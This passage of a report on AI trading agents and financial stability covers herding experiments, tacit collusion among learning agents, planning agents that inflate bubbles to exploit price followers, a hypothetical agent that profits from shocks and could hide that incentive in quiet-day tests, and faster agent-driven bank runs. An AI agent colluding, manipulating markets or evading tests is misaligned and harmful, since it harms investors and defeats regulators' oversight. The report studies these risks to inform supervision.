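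Researchers repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals in London, with language models in place of the people. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader can see the price and all earlier trades, and also receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time. Before seeing the hint, the trader must say what they would do if it were good and if it were bad. A trader who would buy in both cases, after most others have bought, is herding. Four models took part, in four sessions of eight rounds each.

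| | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| *Price fully reflects earlier trades* | | |
| Followed the hint, good or bad | 46% | 61% |
| Herded | 5% | 0% |
| *Price adjusts too slowly* | | |
| Followed the hint, good or bad | 51% | 97% |
| Herded | 6% | 0% |

The models clearly herded less than the professionals, who did not herd much either. But the models differed from one another. In the first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro followed both hints less often than the professionals did, mostly because they chose not to trade on one of them.

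The models avoided herding largely because they gave too little weight to other traders' decisions. In one round, the price stood at 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 after a good hint and 30 after a bad one, which ignored the earlier trades. The correct values given those trades were 96 and 83, both above the price, so it should have bought either way. Copying others can be the most profitable choice when the price adjusts too slowly.

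In one version of the experiment, Hansen and Lee's prompt told the models when herding would be profitable. The models then herded in 47% of their decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. This shows that the models can follow an instruction to herd, not that they would discover the strategy themselves. But an investment firm that tunes its agents for profit has a strong reason to push them toward herding.

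A small change in the set-up also caused large errors. When red stood for a good hint and green for a bad one, reversing the usual association, a quarter of all decisions went against the hints. All of these errors came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got every decision wrong, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. A thousand agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would all have bought on bad news and sold on good news, without copying one another.

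Agents can therefore show little herding in the narrow sense and still make very highly correlated trades. If 1,000 agents always follow their own hints, and each gets a separate hint that is right 70% of the time, about 700 trade the right way and a wrong majority is practically impossible. If they all read the same hint, they all trade the same way, and 30% of the time all 1,000 are wrong. The experiment gave its traders separate hints, but agents that buy their news from the same few services are closer to sharing one hint.

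*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents published in November, discusses these results alongside a study in which language models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their prompts. The two findings are compatible, since an agent can ignore other traders and still copy an analyst's ratings. Researchers have long had ways to measure herding in trading records, but none of the work in the survey applies them to agents that trade in live markets. Nobody yet knows whether agents are more or less correlated with one another than the people they would replace, and that comparison matters more than whether agents are correlated at all.

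### Which links to instability have been measured

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) combines these concerns in one framework. It describes each firm's agents by their autonomy, the diversity of their models and data, their reaction to common signals, their dependence on shared suppliers, and how well supervisors can follow and stop them. Some of these features determine the average correlation between agents' trades, the r in the formula above. This correlation and the other features together affect liquidity, volatility and systemic risk.

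| Feature | Effect that Gong assumes | Evidence from experiments |
|---|---|---|
| More autonomy | Faster and larger reactions | None in these studies |
| More diverse models and data | Lower correlation | Mixing models had mixed effects on bubbles in Ouyang and Sui's simulated markets |
| Stronger reaction to common signals | Higher correlation | Shared false comments caused large pricing errors in the simulation by Ross and colleagues |
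| More shared suppliers | Higher correlation, and failures that hit many firms at once | A shared model maker had no significant effect on correlation between models |
| Better supervision | Less instability | None in these studies |

Gong's framework gives only the direction of each effect, not its size. For example, Gong claims that systemic risk rises disproportionately when autonomy and dependence on shared suppliers grow faster than supervision. That is plausible, but without numbers a regulator cannot use it to determine how much supervision is enough.

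The only data in Gong's paper are the share prices of 31 firms around news about what AI agents can do. In the three trading days around 24 February 2026, shares in companies that service old computer systems fell 6.4% relative to a comparison group of software firms. Investors evidently expected agents to take business from those companies. The data don't show whether agents trade alike, and Gong presents them as an illustration of the framework, not a test of it.

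Central banks are trying to measure some of these links. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, runs *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project simulates a financial market in which language models act as portfolio managers. It will compare how the language models and conventional rule-based managers divide their money between investments and respond to constraints, and examine which conditions make their decisions more or less alike.

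The rule-based managers provide a useful baseline that a market of only language models lacks. But a simulation of portfolio choices may miss what happens within seconds in a falling market. BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and gave no results.

### How far diversity helps

Using agents with different models only partly solves the problem, because circumstances common to all agents still affect their orders. Ross and colleagues divide the remainder of an agent's orders into a part that comes from its family of models, a part that comes from these common circumstances, and a part of its own. In an invented example, these parts account for 30%, 20% and 50% of the variance. If 1,000 agents all use one family, r is 0.5 and their typical total is 22 times that of independent agents. Spreading them evenly over five unrelated families reduces this to 16 times, and giving every agent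 its own family reduces it only to 14 times.

With five families, giving the agents different data would help more. If that turned half of the common part into individual differences, the total would fall to 13 times. Real model families are probably related too, since models from different companies matched each other about as well as models from the same company.

Mixed markets also showed only a modest benefit in Ouyang and Sui's experiment. The average squared pricing error across the fourteen models was 25.4 in single-model markets and 19.8 in mixed markets. Errors fell for six models and rose for eight, because a model that priced well by itself often did worse alongside one that priced poorly. Mixing made the worst outcome less severe but spread some of the mispricing to markets that would otherwise have been calm.

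Different prompts help only if they change how the agents trade. Hansen and Lee told their models to act as a typical human driven partly by greed and fear, a professional trader, an automated adviser or a perfectly rational person. None of these characters herded, and the one with greed and fear followed its hints most closely. Whether the experiment's currency was worthless or worth a million pounds a unit made little difference. Ouyang and Sui's instructions about trends had large effects, but every agent in a market received the same instruction. Telling half the agents to follow trends and the other half to buy below true value would test diversity better.

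Different objectives and starting positions are more promising. In the simulations by Ross and colleagues, the main influence shared by agents from different families was their identical starting portfolio, which led them to run out of cash or shares at about the same time. Real investors already differ in this respect. A pension fund that keeps a fixed share of its money in stocks has to buy after a fall, while a fund that has borrowed may have to sell, even if both use the same model.

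Agents that act differently on calm days may still act alike in a crisis. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers agents that rely more on what others do when they have little evidence of their own. In a panic, all agents lack evidence at once, so even those built on different models may start to follow one another. The paper argues that diverse models cannot prevent this. It proposes setting rules of interaction that keep agents from deferring more to others under stress, or dividing agents into groups that face separate environments.

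No single firm has much reason to provide the variety. Ross and colleagues point out that each firm gains from using the most capable model it can get, even if a mixture of models would make the market safer. An agent in a market of 1,000 belongs to only 0.2% of all pairs of agents. If its owner accepted lower returns to make it completely independent of the others, the average correlation would fall from 0.1 to 0.0998.

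## Collusion and the exploitation of slower traders

Agents that run on the same model can trade alike without reacting to one another. When agents meet the same rivals thousands of times, they can also learn how those rivals react, and may settle on behaviour that enriches them at everyone else's expense. Economists call it collusion when rivals earn more by holding back than they would in open competition, even if the rivals are learning programs that have made no agreement and sent no messages.

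### How two agents learn to hold back

Suppose two trading agents discover before anyone else that a share is worth £12 more than its price. Every 1,000 shares they buy push the price up by £1. If each buys 3,000, the price rises by £6 and each makes £18,000. If one buys 4,000 and the other buys 3,000, the first makes £20,000 and the second makes £15,000. If both buy 4,000, each makes only £16,000.

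In a single round, buying 4,000 is better whatever the rival does. The agents, however, get news of this kind again and again, and they learn from the results. A common method is Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit Q from each action a in each situation s. After a round that earns a profit r and leads to a new situation s′, the agent updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

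Here α is the weight on new experience, δ is the weight on profits one round later, and the last term is the best estimate available in the new situation. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, and these trials become rarer over time. If the situation includes the last price rise, two such agents can come to collude as follows:

1. Both try quantities at random. In some rounds both happen to buy 3,000, and their estimates for that quantity go up.
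2. One agent tries 4,000. It earns an extra £2,000, and the price rises by £7 instead of £6.
3. The other agent has done badly in the past when it bought 3,000 after a £7 rise, so it now buys 4,000. Both earn £16,000 for the next two rounds.
4. Those poorer rounds lower the first agent's estimate for the original deviation. With δ = 0.95, it gained £2,000 and then lost about £3,700, which is £2,000 × (0.95 + 0.95²).
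5. Both return to 3,000 and, as random trials die out, stay there.

Neither agent needs to know that it has a rival, because the price contains all the information needed to retaliate. Winston Dou, a finance professor at the Wharton School, told the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, that under such collusion "no one will trade too aggressively relative to others."

Other investors bear the cost. Competing agents would have closed £8 of the £12 gap between the share's price and its value, but the colluding pair closes only £6. A pension fund that happens to sell that day gets £2 less for each share, and anyone who judges the company by its share price gets a less accurate estimate of its value.

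### Two routes to collusive profits

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether this happens in a fuller model of a financial market. At a 2025 workshop, the finance researcher Hao Yang described its model as a repeated, generalised version of Albert Kyle's classic 1985 model. In that model, an informed trader hides among people who trade for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sees only the total of all orders.

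The new version has several informed speculators, all of them Q-learning agents. It also has a market maker, long-term investors who ignore news, and noise traders, whose orders are unrelated to the asset's value. Dou and his colleagues compared the speculators' profits with what they would earn if each maximised its immediate profit, and with what a perfect cartel would earn.

Goldstein (2026) explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that profits rose well above the competitive level when noise trading was low or high, but not in between.

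When there was little noise, the agents learned to retaliate if the price passed a threshold, much as in the example above. This works because the price reveals a deviation. If noise traders move the price by about 20 pence, a rise of £7 instead of £6 is clearly a deviation, but if they move it by £5, the extra pound could have come from them.

When there was a lot of noise, the agents held back because they had wrongly learned to avoid large trades. Suppose an agent buys 4,000 shares just as noise traders push the price up, and it loses money. The value for large purchases in its table falls, so it stops making them and never discovers that it was unlucky. An estimate that is too high corrects itself, because the agent keeps choosing that action and does worse than expected, but an estimate that is too low can last forever. This bias is strongest for large purchases, since the same random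 price move causes a bigger loss on a bigger position. The three economists call the retaliation "artificial intelligence" and this learning bias "artificial stupidity".

Besides noise, the mechanism behind the collusion depends on how unequally information is spread and how efficient prices are, according to a table in Ji's slides. Retaliation appears only where both are low, and the learning bias produces the collusion in the other three combinations. A regulator who looked only for agents that punish one another would therefore miss many cases.

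Both routes reduced liquidity and left prices containing less of the speculators' information. Liquidity probably fell because each share bought by a cautious speculator signals a larger gap between price and value, so the market maker has to move the price further for every order, including orders from people with no information about the value.

This kind of collusion makes a market worse without necessarily making it unstable. Cautious speculators may even dampen price movements on ordinary days. But lower liquidity makes forced sales more disruptive, and prices that reflect only half of a piece of news still have to adjust to the rest.

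### Bubbles that exploit price followers

The same three economists have since studied agents that plan ahead, and in those simulations the harm to stability is much more direct. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market with a few informed speculators, investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs who buy underpriced shares and sell overpriced ones, but only up to a limit. In October, Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presented the work as showing how AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate the investors who follow prices.

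The agents in the earlier study reacted to past results. The speculators in the new study also use a planning module to predict how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. After good news, they buy together and push the price above the share's true value. The rise attracts price followers, who push it higher still. The speculators then sell together to these followers, and the price comes back down. They can do the same in reverse after bad news.

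A small invented model, much simpler than the one in the study, shows why this can pay. Good news raises a share's true value from £100 to £110, and everyone knows it. Each 1,000 shares that speculators hold add £1 to the price. For each £1 by which the price rose in the last round, followers' purchases add £k in this round. Take k = 0.5:

| Round | What happens | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Before the news | £100.00 |
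| 1 | Speculators buy 5,000 shares | £115.00 |
| 2 | Followers react to the £15 rise by buying 7,500, and speculators sell everything | £117.50 |
| 3 | The last rise was only £2.50, so followers sell most of what they bought | £111.25 |
| 4 | Followers react to the fall by selling shares they already owned | £106.88 |

The speculators knowingly paid £5 too much and still made £2.50 a share, or £12,500. The followers lost £6.25 on each of the 6,250 shares they sold in round 3.

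If the speculators buy S thousand shares in round 1, their profit in thousands of pounds is

S[k(10 + S) − S] = S[10k − (1 − k)S]

The followers add k(10 + S) to the price in round 2, and the speculators' own sale lowers it by S. For k below 1, the speculators' best purchase is S = 10k / (2(1 − k)). At k = 0 there are no followers, so the speculators have nothing to gain. The next table gives this purchase for three values of k, along with the fall in price from its highest to its lowest point.

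| k | Shares bought | Profit | Fall with speculators | Fall without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,250 | £1,250 | £2.70 | £2.30 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | £12,500 | £10.60 | £6.90 |
| 0.8 | 20,000 | £80,000 | £40.60 | £14.10 |

The speculators have little effect when k is small, but when it is large they earn far more and turn a moderate overshoot into a crash. In the simulations, learning agents likewise settled on creating and exploiting bubbles when feedback trading was strong. Arbitrageurs are the natural remedy. If they were willing to sell twice as much for every pound of overpricing, k would halve. A plan that pays well at k = 0.8 is worth about a twelfth as much at k = 0.4.

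In the invented model, the speculators act as one trader, but real rivals would find it hard to stick to such a plan. Dou identifies two obstacles. The first is that once a large bubble exists, each speculator would rather sell before the others. In the example, if two speculators hold 2,500 shares each, the one who sells first gets £120 and the other £117.50. The second obstacle is that punishment is weak when no large bubble forms, so a speculator who never joins in has little to fear. The agents nevertheless learned, without communicating, a more elaborate set of price triggers that kept them coordinated. Goldstein's slides describe the result as a bubble followed by a "crash-like reversal".

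Informed traders can exploit price followers without AI. In a well-known model from 1990, rational speculators buy ahead of them. *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing* (2012) generalises that model and includes a case in which the speculators stabilise the price rather than destabilise it. The newer claim is that several AI agents can learn to coordinate both their purchases and their exit, which human traders could hardly do without talking to one another.

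This is the clearest case so far of instability caused by mixing two kinds of trader. Followers overshoot less when there are no speculators, who in turn need followers to sell to. The obvious followers are people who buy whatever has recently gone up, but the language models in Ouyang and Sui's experiment also expected price rises to continue, so someone who hands their savings to an agent could end up on the losing side too.

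### An agent that profits from a shock

In his speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, suggests that a trading agent could learn to amplify shocks that others cause. He imagines two agents. "Val" estimates what assets are worth and buys the cheap ones. "Flo" predicts what other traders are about to do, and will sell an asset that is already cheap if more selling is on the way. A sudden change in supply and demand hurts Val, but Flo can profit from it. Hall asks why an agent that profits from such changes would not act to make them larger or more likely.

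Suppose Flo may trade at most 1,000 shares at a time, and a trade of that size moves the price by £1. Bad news has pushed a share from £100 to £96, and other investors have left stop-loss orders to sell 5,000 shares if it reaches £95. Flo sells 1,000 shares at £95, the stop-loss orders push the price down to £90, and Flo buys back at £91 for a profit of £4,000. If Flo tries the same trade on a quiet day, the price goes from £100 to £99 and back, no stop-loss orders are triggered, and Flo loses £1,000.

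Such an agent would therefore look harmless in any test that used only quiet days. Hall also notes that the incentive might stay hidden until a shock hits. He proposes stress tests that search for it, trials in simulated markets with many agents, and training that builds in the regulator's rule book. Testers would also need to find out whether an agent values compliance itself or has only learned to avoid getting caught. Rules against market abuse already restrain human traders, who have the same incentive, so Hall's proposals extend an existing approach.

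The argument is a thought experiment, and Hall said in 2024 that he was not seeing these risks in the market. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he warned that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

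There is little experimental evidence on manipulative agents. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, which used cryptocurrency prices, gave one agent a reward designed to make it a manipulator. That agent had fewer periods of stress than the others, but they lasted longer. Its trades could not move the price, so it could not manipulate anyone, and the result is more informative about the agent's own risks than about the market's.

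### When unequal agents become a stability problem

Most people will meet a stronger agent during an ordinary purchase, such as a used car or a phone contract. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had language models negotiate consumer purchases as buyers and sellers, and different models got significantly different deals for their users. Some models overspent or accepted unreasonable offers. A household that spends £20,000 a year through an agent that pays 3% too much loses £600. That is unfair, especially if richer households have better agents, but a steady loss of this size doesn't make a market crash.

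Exploiting slower traders can make a market less stable if those traders leave. Suppose that out of every 100 trades with a market maker, 10 come from agents that know the price is about to move by £1, and 90 come from ordinary customers. The market maker charges c pounds on each trade and breaks even when 90c = 10(1 − c), so c is 10 pence. If half of the ordinary customers stop trading, the charge has to rise to 18 pence. If that drives away half of those who remain, it has to rise to 31 pence. Each departure makes trading more expensive for the rest, and beyond some point the market maker may have too few customers to stay in business.

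Losses that come all at once are also more dangerous than the same losses spread over a year. The price followers in the bubble example lose within a few rounds, and if they bought with borrowed money, they all have to sell at the same time. A regulator concerned with stability should therefore ask whether weaker participants lose together, and whether their losses make them sell or leave.

Goldstein expects human traders to survive because they have information that algorithms lack, although AI agents are better at processing market data and learning from prices. He adds in his slides that people have an advantage in many cases, according to initial theoretical work. An investor who knows a company well and trades rarely may be less vulnerable to AI speculators than a person whose cheap agent trades every hour based on price charts.

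### Whether it would work in real markets

Goldstein considers these simulations a good guide to real markets because the agents, unlike people in an experiment, do not know whether they are in a laboratory. This is true of agents that are just tables of numbers, but less clearly true of language models, which can sometimes recognise a test. More importantly, an agent that behaves the same way everywhere can still get different results against different rivals.

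Most agents that companies now deploy run on language models, so it matters how these differ from simpler learners. *Ex Machina* simulated investors deciding whether to pull their money out of a fund, using both language models and simpler Q-learning agents. The Q-learning agents coordinated with one another but withdrew too early. The language models came closer to what economic theory predicts, and differences in their beliefs weakened their coordination. That is some reason to expect less collusion from them in trading. However, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) found that they quickly colluded when setting prices, reaching prices above the competitive level, and that seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high those prices went.

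That speed also weakens the objection that collusion takes too long to learn. The objection does apply to Q-learning, and Yang notes in summarising the Dou study that it concerns behaviour once learning has stabilised. Suppose a Q-learning agent must test each of 1,500 table entries 100 times. This takes about six trading days at one trade a second, but about 600 years at one trade a day, and the market would change many times before then. Firms can train agents in simulations beforehand, though retaliation that works against simulated rivals may fail against real ones. A language model has already been trained on text about price wars and needs far fewer trials.

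New competitors are a more serious obstacle to collusion. If a third trader with the same information joins the two who buy 3,000 shares each, and also buys 3,000, the price rises by £9 of the missing £12. Each of the first two then makes a profit of £9,000 instead of £18,000. Retaliation would cost the newcomer money as well, so entry does not guarantee competition, and few traders have the same information. But *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), a theoretical study of repeated price-setting, finds that even one person who sets prices by hand instead of using an agent can break up collusion and bring prices down.

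Human participants can thus protect a market from colluding sellers, but by chasing rising prices they can also give planning speculators a reason to create bubbles. Price followers may learn from a bubble. Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2023), in *Once Burned, Twice Shy?*, trained simulated traders by reinforcement learning and found that those with experience of a bubble traded on value instead of momentum. If real investors learned the same lesson, k would fall and the scheme would become unprofitable. But new investors arrive in every boom, and an agent that starts each day with no memory of its losses can repeat them for as long as its owner can afford to cover them.

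## Faster bank runs

People who never trade can still lose savings if their bank is emptied by other people's agents. In a bank run, people rush to withdraw their money because they expect others to withdraw theirs. Banks are exposed to runs because they promise to repay many deposits at any time but lend most of the money out for years.

### How a sound bank can fail

The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig gave the standard explanation of bank runs in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). In their model, people don't know in advance when they will need their money. A bank pools their savings, pays those who need cash early, and earns a better return for the rest by investing for longer. This works if only people with a real need withdraw early. But if the others expect a rush, it makes sense for them to join it, and a bank that would otherwise have survived fails.

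Suppose each depositor has put 1 into a bank, which has invested all of it. Anyone may take out 1 at any time. Assets that the bank holds to the end pay 1.5, but assets it sells early fetch only 0.8, so it must sell 1.25 units to repay one person (1 / 0.8 = 1.25). If a fraction f of depositors leaves early, each of the others gets

1.5 × (1 − 1.25f) / (1 − f)

Waiting beats withdrawing as long as this is more than 1:

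1.5 − 1.875f > 1 − f

0.5 > 0.875f

f < 0.571

| Share who leave early | Assets left per original depositor | Payment to each person who waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 1.41 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 57% | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 |

A depositor should wait if they expect fewer than 57% to leave and hurry if they expect more, because the bank runs out of assets once 80% have left. Either expectation comes true if everybody shares it. The bank is sound in that it could pay everyone 1.5 if they all waited. The model doesn't explain why people expect a run on one day and not another.

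### What agents change

Most depositors rarely check on their bank, and this protects it. Suppose that only 40% of deposits belong to people who would notice trouble and act in time. Even if all of them withdrew, those who waited would get 1.25, so the attentive depositors have no reason to run. If the owners of half of the other deposits then hand their accounts to agents that watch the bank all day, the attentive share rises to 70%, and a run can succeed even though the bank's loans are as good as before.

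Agents also look for better interest rates. A customer with £10,000 in an account that pays one percentage point less than a rival's loses £100 a year, and many people put up with this because moving the money is a chore. An agent can move it without any effort from the customer, so banks would have to pay more on accounts that allow withdrawals at any time. If competition forces the bank in the example to pay customers who withdraw early 1.1 instead of 1, the tipping point falls from 57% to 42%.

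A faster run also lowers the tipping point, because a bank that has to sell loans in an afternoon gets less for them than one that has a month. If the early-sale price is 0.7 instead of 0.8, the tipping point falls to 44%.

People with phones can already withdraw their money very quickly. On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology companies, announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and a plan to raise new capital. The next day, depositors asked to withdraw more than $40 billion, according to *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026). That was about a quarter of the bank's deposits. Customers had queued requests to withdraw roughly another $100 billion when regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

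Silicon Valley Bank is better evidence that runs can be fast than that they can bring down sound banks, because higher interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds by almost as much as its entire capital. Its customers were also unusual, since many were companies with large balances whose founders and investors talked to one another. Agents could make ordinary households react as quickly as those companies did, and respond to signs of strain before any rumour had spread.

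### Barr's warning

In *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), a speech in Milan on 16 November, Michael Barr warned that AI agents could accelerate bank runs. Barr is a governor of the US Federal Reserve and led its review of the Silicon Valley Bank failure. He said that agents might detect differences in yield or signs of financial strain and move deposits automatically, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). He spoke of runs that take only minutes, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026).

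Barr also said that major banks had found agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable authorisation or confirmation that the actions matched what the customers wanted. Nobody has described this activity as a run, but it would put a bank in a difficult position during one. The bank may pay out money the owners never asked for if it lets unverified agents through, but blocking them would stop some customers from getting their money when they want it, which looks very much like the bank has run out of cash.

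Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the contacts in a recent Federal Reserve survey named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. That figure is weak evidence about runs, because Barr raised that danger himself, and the survey worries Reuters lists are cyberattacks, the complex financing of AI companies, and a fall in share prices if AI earnings slow.

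According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, he wants safeguards including explicit consent for specific actions and technical limits on what an agent can do. If the owner has to approve every transfer, much of the old delay will return because many people won't answer immediately. But owners will still react faster if they get a message like "Your bank may be in trouble. Move your savings?" than if they get none.

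*AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that technical hurdles and depositor inertia would stop Meta's Muse or another agent from moving all consumers' deposits out of their banks any time soon. The restrictions that large American banks have placed on outside agents are one hurdle, and few people in the British poll were willing to let an AI assistant move their savings. However, the run in the example needs only 57% of deposits. That is a share of money rather than of customers, so a few companies with large balances could matter more than thousands of households.

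### Learning agents and language models in a simulated fund

An agent that can move money instantly might still choose not to. *Ex Machina*, the study of fund withdrawals by Sophia Kazinnik of Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab and three co-authors, tested when Q-learning agents and language models leave their money in a fund. The fund's payoffs follow the same formula as the bank's in the example. Of 50 investors, 30 could redeem their shares early for 1 each, and the other 20 never did. To raise 1, the fund had to sell 1.25 units of assets. Investments held to the end paid between 0.8 and 2, in 25 steps representing economic conditions from weak to strong.

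If the final return is below 1, everyone should redeem. If it is above about 1.53, everyone should stay, whatever the others do. In between, each investor does best by doing what they expect the others to do. The example's return of 1.5 is just inside this range, because an investor who expects the other 29 to redeem would get 0.98 by staying.

The Q-learning agents went through 25 separate training runs of 500,000 episodes each. The language-model agents were copies of DeepSeek's R1 model. Each copy read a description of the rules and made one decision without practice. The researchers repeated this three times.

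| Situation | Q-learning agents | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows the final return | All switch from redeeming to staying at one level of return | In the middle range, some redeem and others stay |
| Same average return, but the fund sometimes pays nothing | Redeem too often, even when the economy is strong | No real change |
| Each investor sees only a rough private estimate of the economy | Some keep redeeming when staying would be better for all | Switch close to the level that theory predicts |

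The second situation shows most clearly why the kind of AI matters. Suppose the fund has an 80% chance of paying 2 and otherwise pays nothing. The average payoff is 1.6, compared with 1 for redeeming, so an investor who cares only about the average should stay. A language model can calculate this from the description. A Q-learning agent instead keeps a running estimate of the payoff from staying and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new result. If the estimate starts at 1.6, five failures in a row lower it to 0.94. Redeeming then looks better, and the agent stays only in its random trials, which become increasingly rare.

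The chance of five failures in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but a training run has half a million episodes. Each agent that leaves also lowers the return for those who stay, giving them another reason to leave. The researchers call this pattern the "hot stove effect", and it resembles the "artificial stupidity" of the trading agents that had wrongly learned to avoid large trades. Adjusting how the agents learn could reduce it.

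Kazinnik calls such results "a new form of model risk" in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025). A bank supervisor who knew everything about the fund's investments but not how the investors' agents made decisions would have predicted the wrong outcome.

The language models had a different weakness. Identical copies with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do, which kept them from all running together but made the outcome hard to forecast. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) conclude that language models are less prone to runs but behave unpredictably. Disagreement among investors is much less harmful than a full run. If half of the 30 active investors redeem when the return is 1.5, those who stay still get 1.34.

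### Less reassuring results from newer language models

Fu and colleagues tested seven language models as depositors in 35 simulated banks in September 2026, and 27 of the banks failed. They failed even though each bank could lose about 57% of its deposits before becoming insolvent, almost the same share as in the example. Each bank had fifteen depositors, all running on the same model, who could withdraw in any of twelve rounds. Waiting until the end paid 1.114 per unit, while assets sold early sold for 0.85.

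Survival also depended on the model. All five banks with DeepSeek depositors survived, as did two of five with MiniMax and one of five with Qwen. None survived with the other four models, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. *Ex Machina* also used a DeepSeek model, so its good results may reflect that company's models more than language models in general. The comparison is imperfect because Fu and colleagues ran DeepSeek at a lower reasoning setting to stop it from thinking for too long.

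Several features of the test made runs more likely. Waiting earned only 11%, the agents saw how much others had withdrawn in the previous round, and their instructions included a reminder that heavy withdrawals may indicate elevated risk. Each agent also gave a probability of withdrawing, which the simulation used to draw its action at random. A depositor who gives a probability of just 7% in every round has a 58% chance of leaving within twelve rounds, so a bank full of fairly calm depositors could still fail. The agents in the test did not stay calm, however, and their average stated probability rose towards 53%.

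Neither experiment mixed different models or included people, and neither had deposit insurance.

### Deposit insurance

Deposit insurance repays depositors if their bank fails. Diamond and Dybvig proposed it as a remedy for runs because someone with full insurance gets at least 1 by waiting, whatever the others do, and so has no reason to join a run. Partial coverage can also prevent a run. If half of all deposits are insured and stay in the bank, at most 50% can leave, which is below the tipping point of 57%. If a hurried sale brings in only 0.7, however, the tipping point is 44%, and the uninsured half can make the bank fail by withdrawing.

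American deposit insurance generally covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank. More than 90% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured, and the government promised to protect them only after the bank had failed. Agents could help, because an agent can easily spread a million dollars over four banks and keep all of it insured.

Deposit insurance also doesn't stop agents from moving money to get a better interest rate. If enough of them do so at once, the bank has to sell assets, as it would in a panic. Insurance doesn't cover money that an agent sends to the wrong place either. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the bank has told customers they are responsible for what their agents do with their money. Runs can also happen outside banks. An expert interviewed by Banking Dive mentions insurance companies and the issuers of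 stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value such as one dollar. An agent that pays in stablecoins may therefore hold its owner's money where deposit insurance doesn't cover it.

### Withdrawal limits

Suppose the bank announces that it will stop paying once depositors have withdrawn 40% of deposits. Anyone who waits is then sure of at least 1.25, so nobody has a reason to run and the bank may never need to use the limit. Diamond and Dybvig showed that this works if the bank knows how many people really need their money early. If more people need it than the bank expected, some of them can't pay wages or rent.

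A limit on the speed of withdrawals gives much less protection. In Fu and colleagues' simulation, banks could pay out no more than a quarter of the original deposits per round, but a sustained run could still make a bank fail in the third round. Such a limit mainly gives time to respond, for example for the central bank to arrange an emergency loan. Agents may also try to withdraw before a limit takes effect, so a bank that hints at one could start the run it wants to prevent. Kazinnik hopes to test how different kinds of AI respond to withdrawal fees and limits.

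Depositors can also agree to stay. When Fu and colleagues let them form coalitions whose members had to give notice before leaving, the number of banks that failed fell from 27 of 35 to nine. When banks instead offered to pay depositors who promised to stay, 16 failed, partly because the promised payments added to their debts. Coalitions made little difference with the two GPT models, where nine of ten banks still failed. Fixed-term savings accounts already work similarly, and an agent looking for the best rate might well choose one.

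### Larger liquid reserves

A bank that keeps more cash has to sell fewer assets early. If the bank in the example holds a share c of its money in cash, which earns nothing, the tipping point becomes (0.5 + 0.375c) / 0.875. If nobody leaves early, the payment to depositors falls to 1.5 − 0.5c.

| Share held in cash | Tipping point | Payment if nobody leaves early |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 1.50 |
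| 30% | 70% | 1.35 |
| 50% | 79% | 1.25 |
| 80% | 91% | 1.10 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

If agents raise the attentive share of deposits from 40% to 70%, a bank with 30% in cash is only just safe, because depositors who waited would get exactly 1 if all the attentive ones left. The bank needs 50% in cash to pay them 1.25, as the bank without cash could when 40% were attentive. A bank is completely safe only if it lends nothing, and even holding 50% in cash halves what it can lend and costs each patient depositor 0.25 if nobody leaves early.

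Smaller increases in cash may not help much once agents are inclined to run. When Fu and colleagues gave the bank a third more cash and better investments, three of 20 banks survived, up from one of 20 with the same four models before the change. Silicon Valley Bank would have needed enough cash to pay out about a quarter of its deposits on the first day and more than half on the second.

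## How losses spread between the AI-run and human-run economy

In economics, contagion is the spread of losses or failures from one firm, market or country to others. For example, a bank that quickly sells bonds to repay depositors lowers the price of the same bonds that others own. Likewise, a company that fails in a market run by AI agents can hurt people who have never used an agent.

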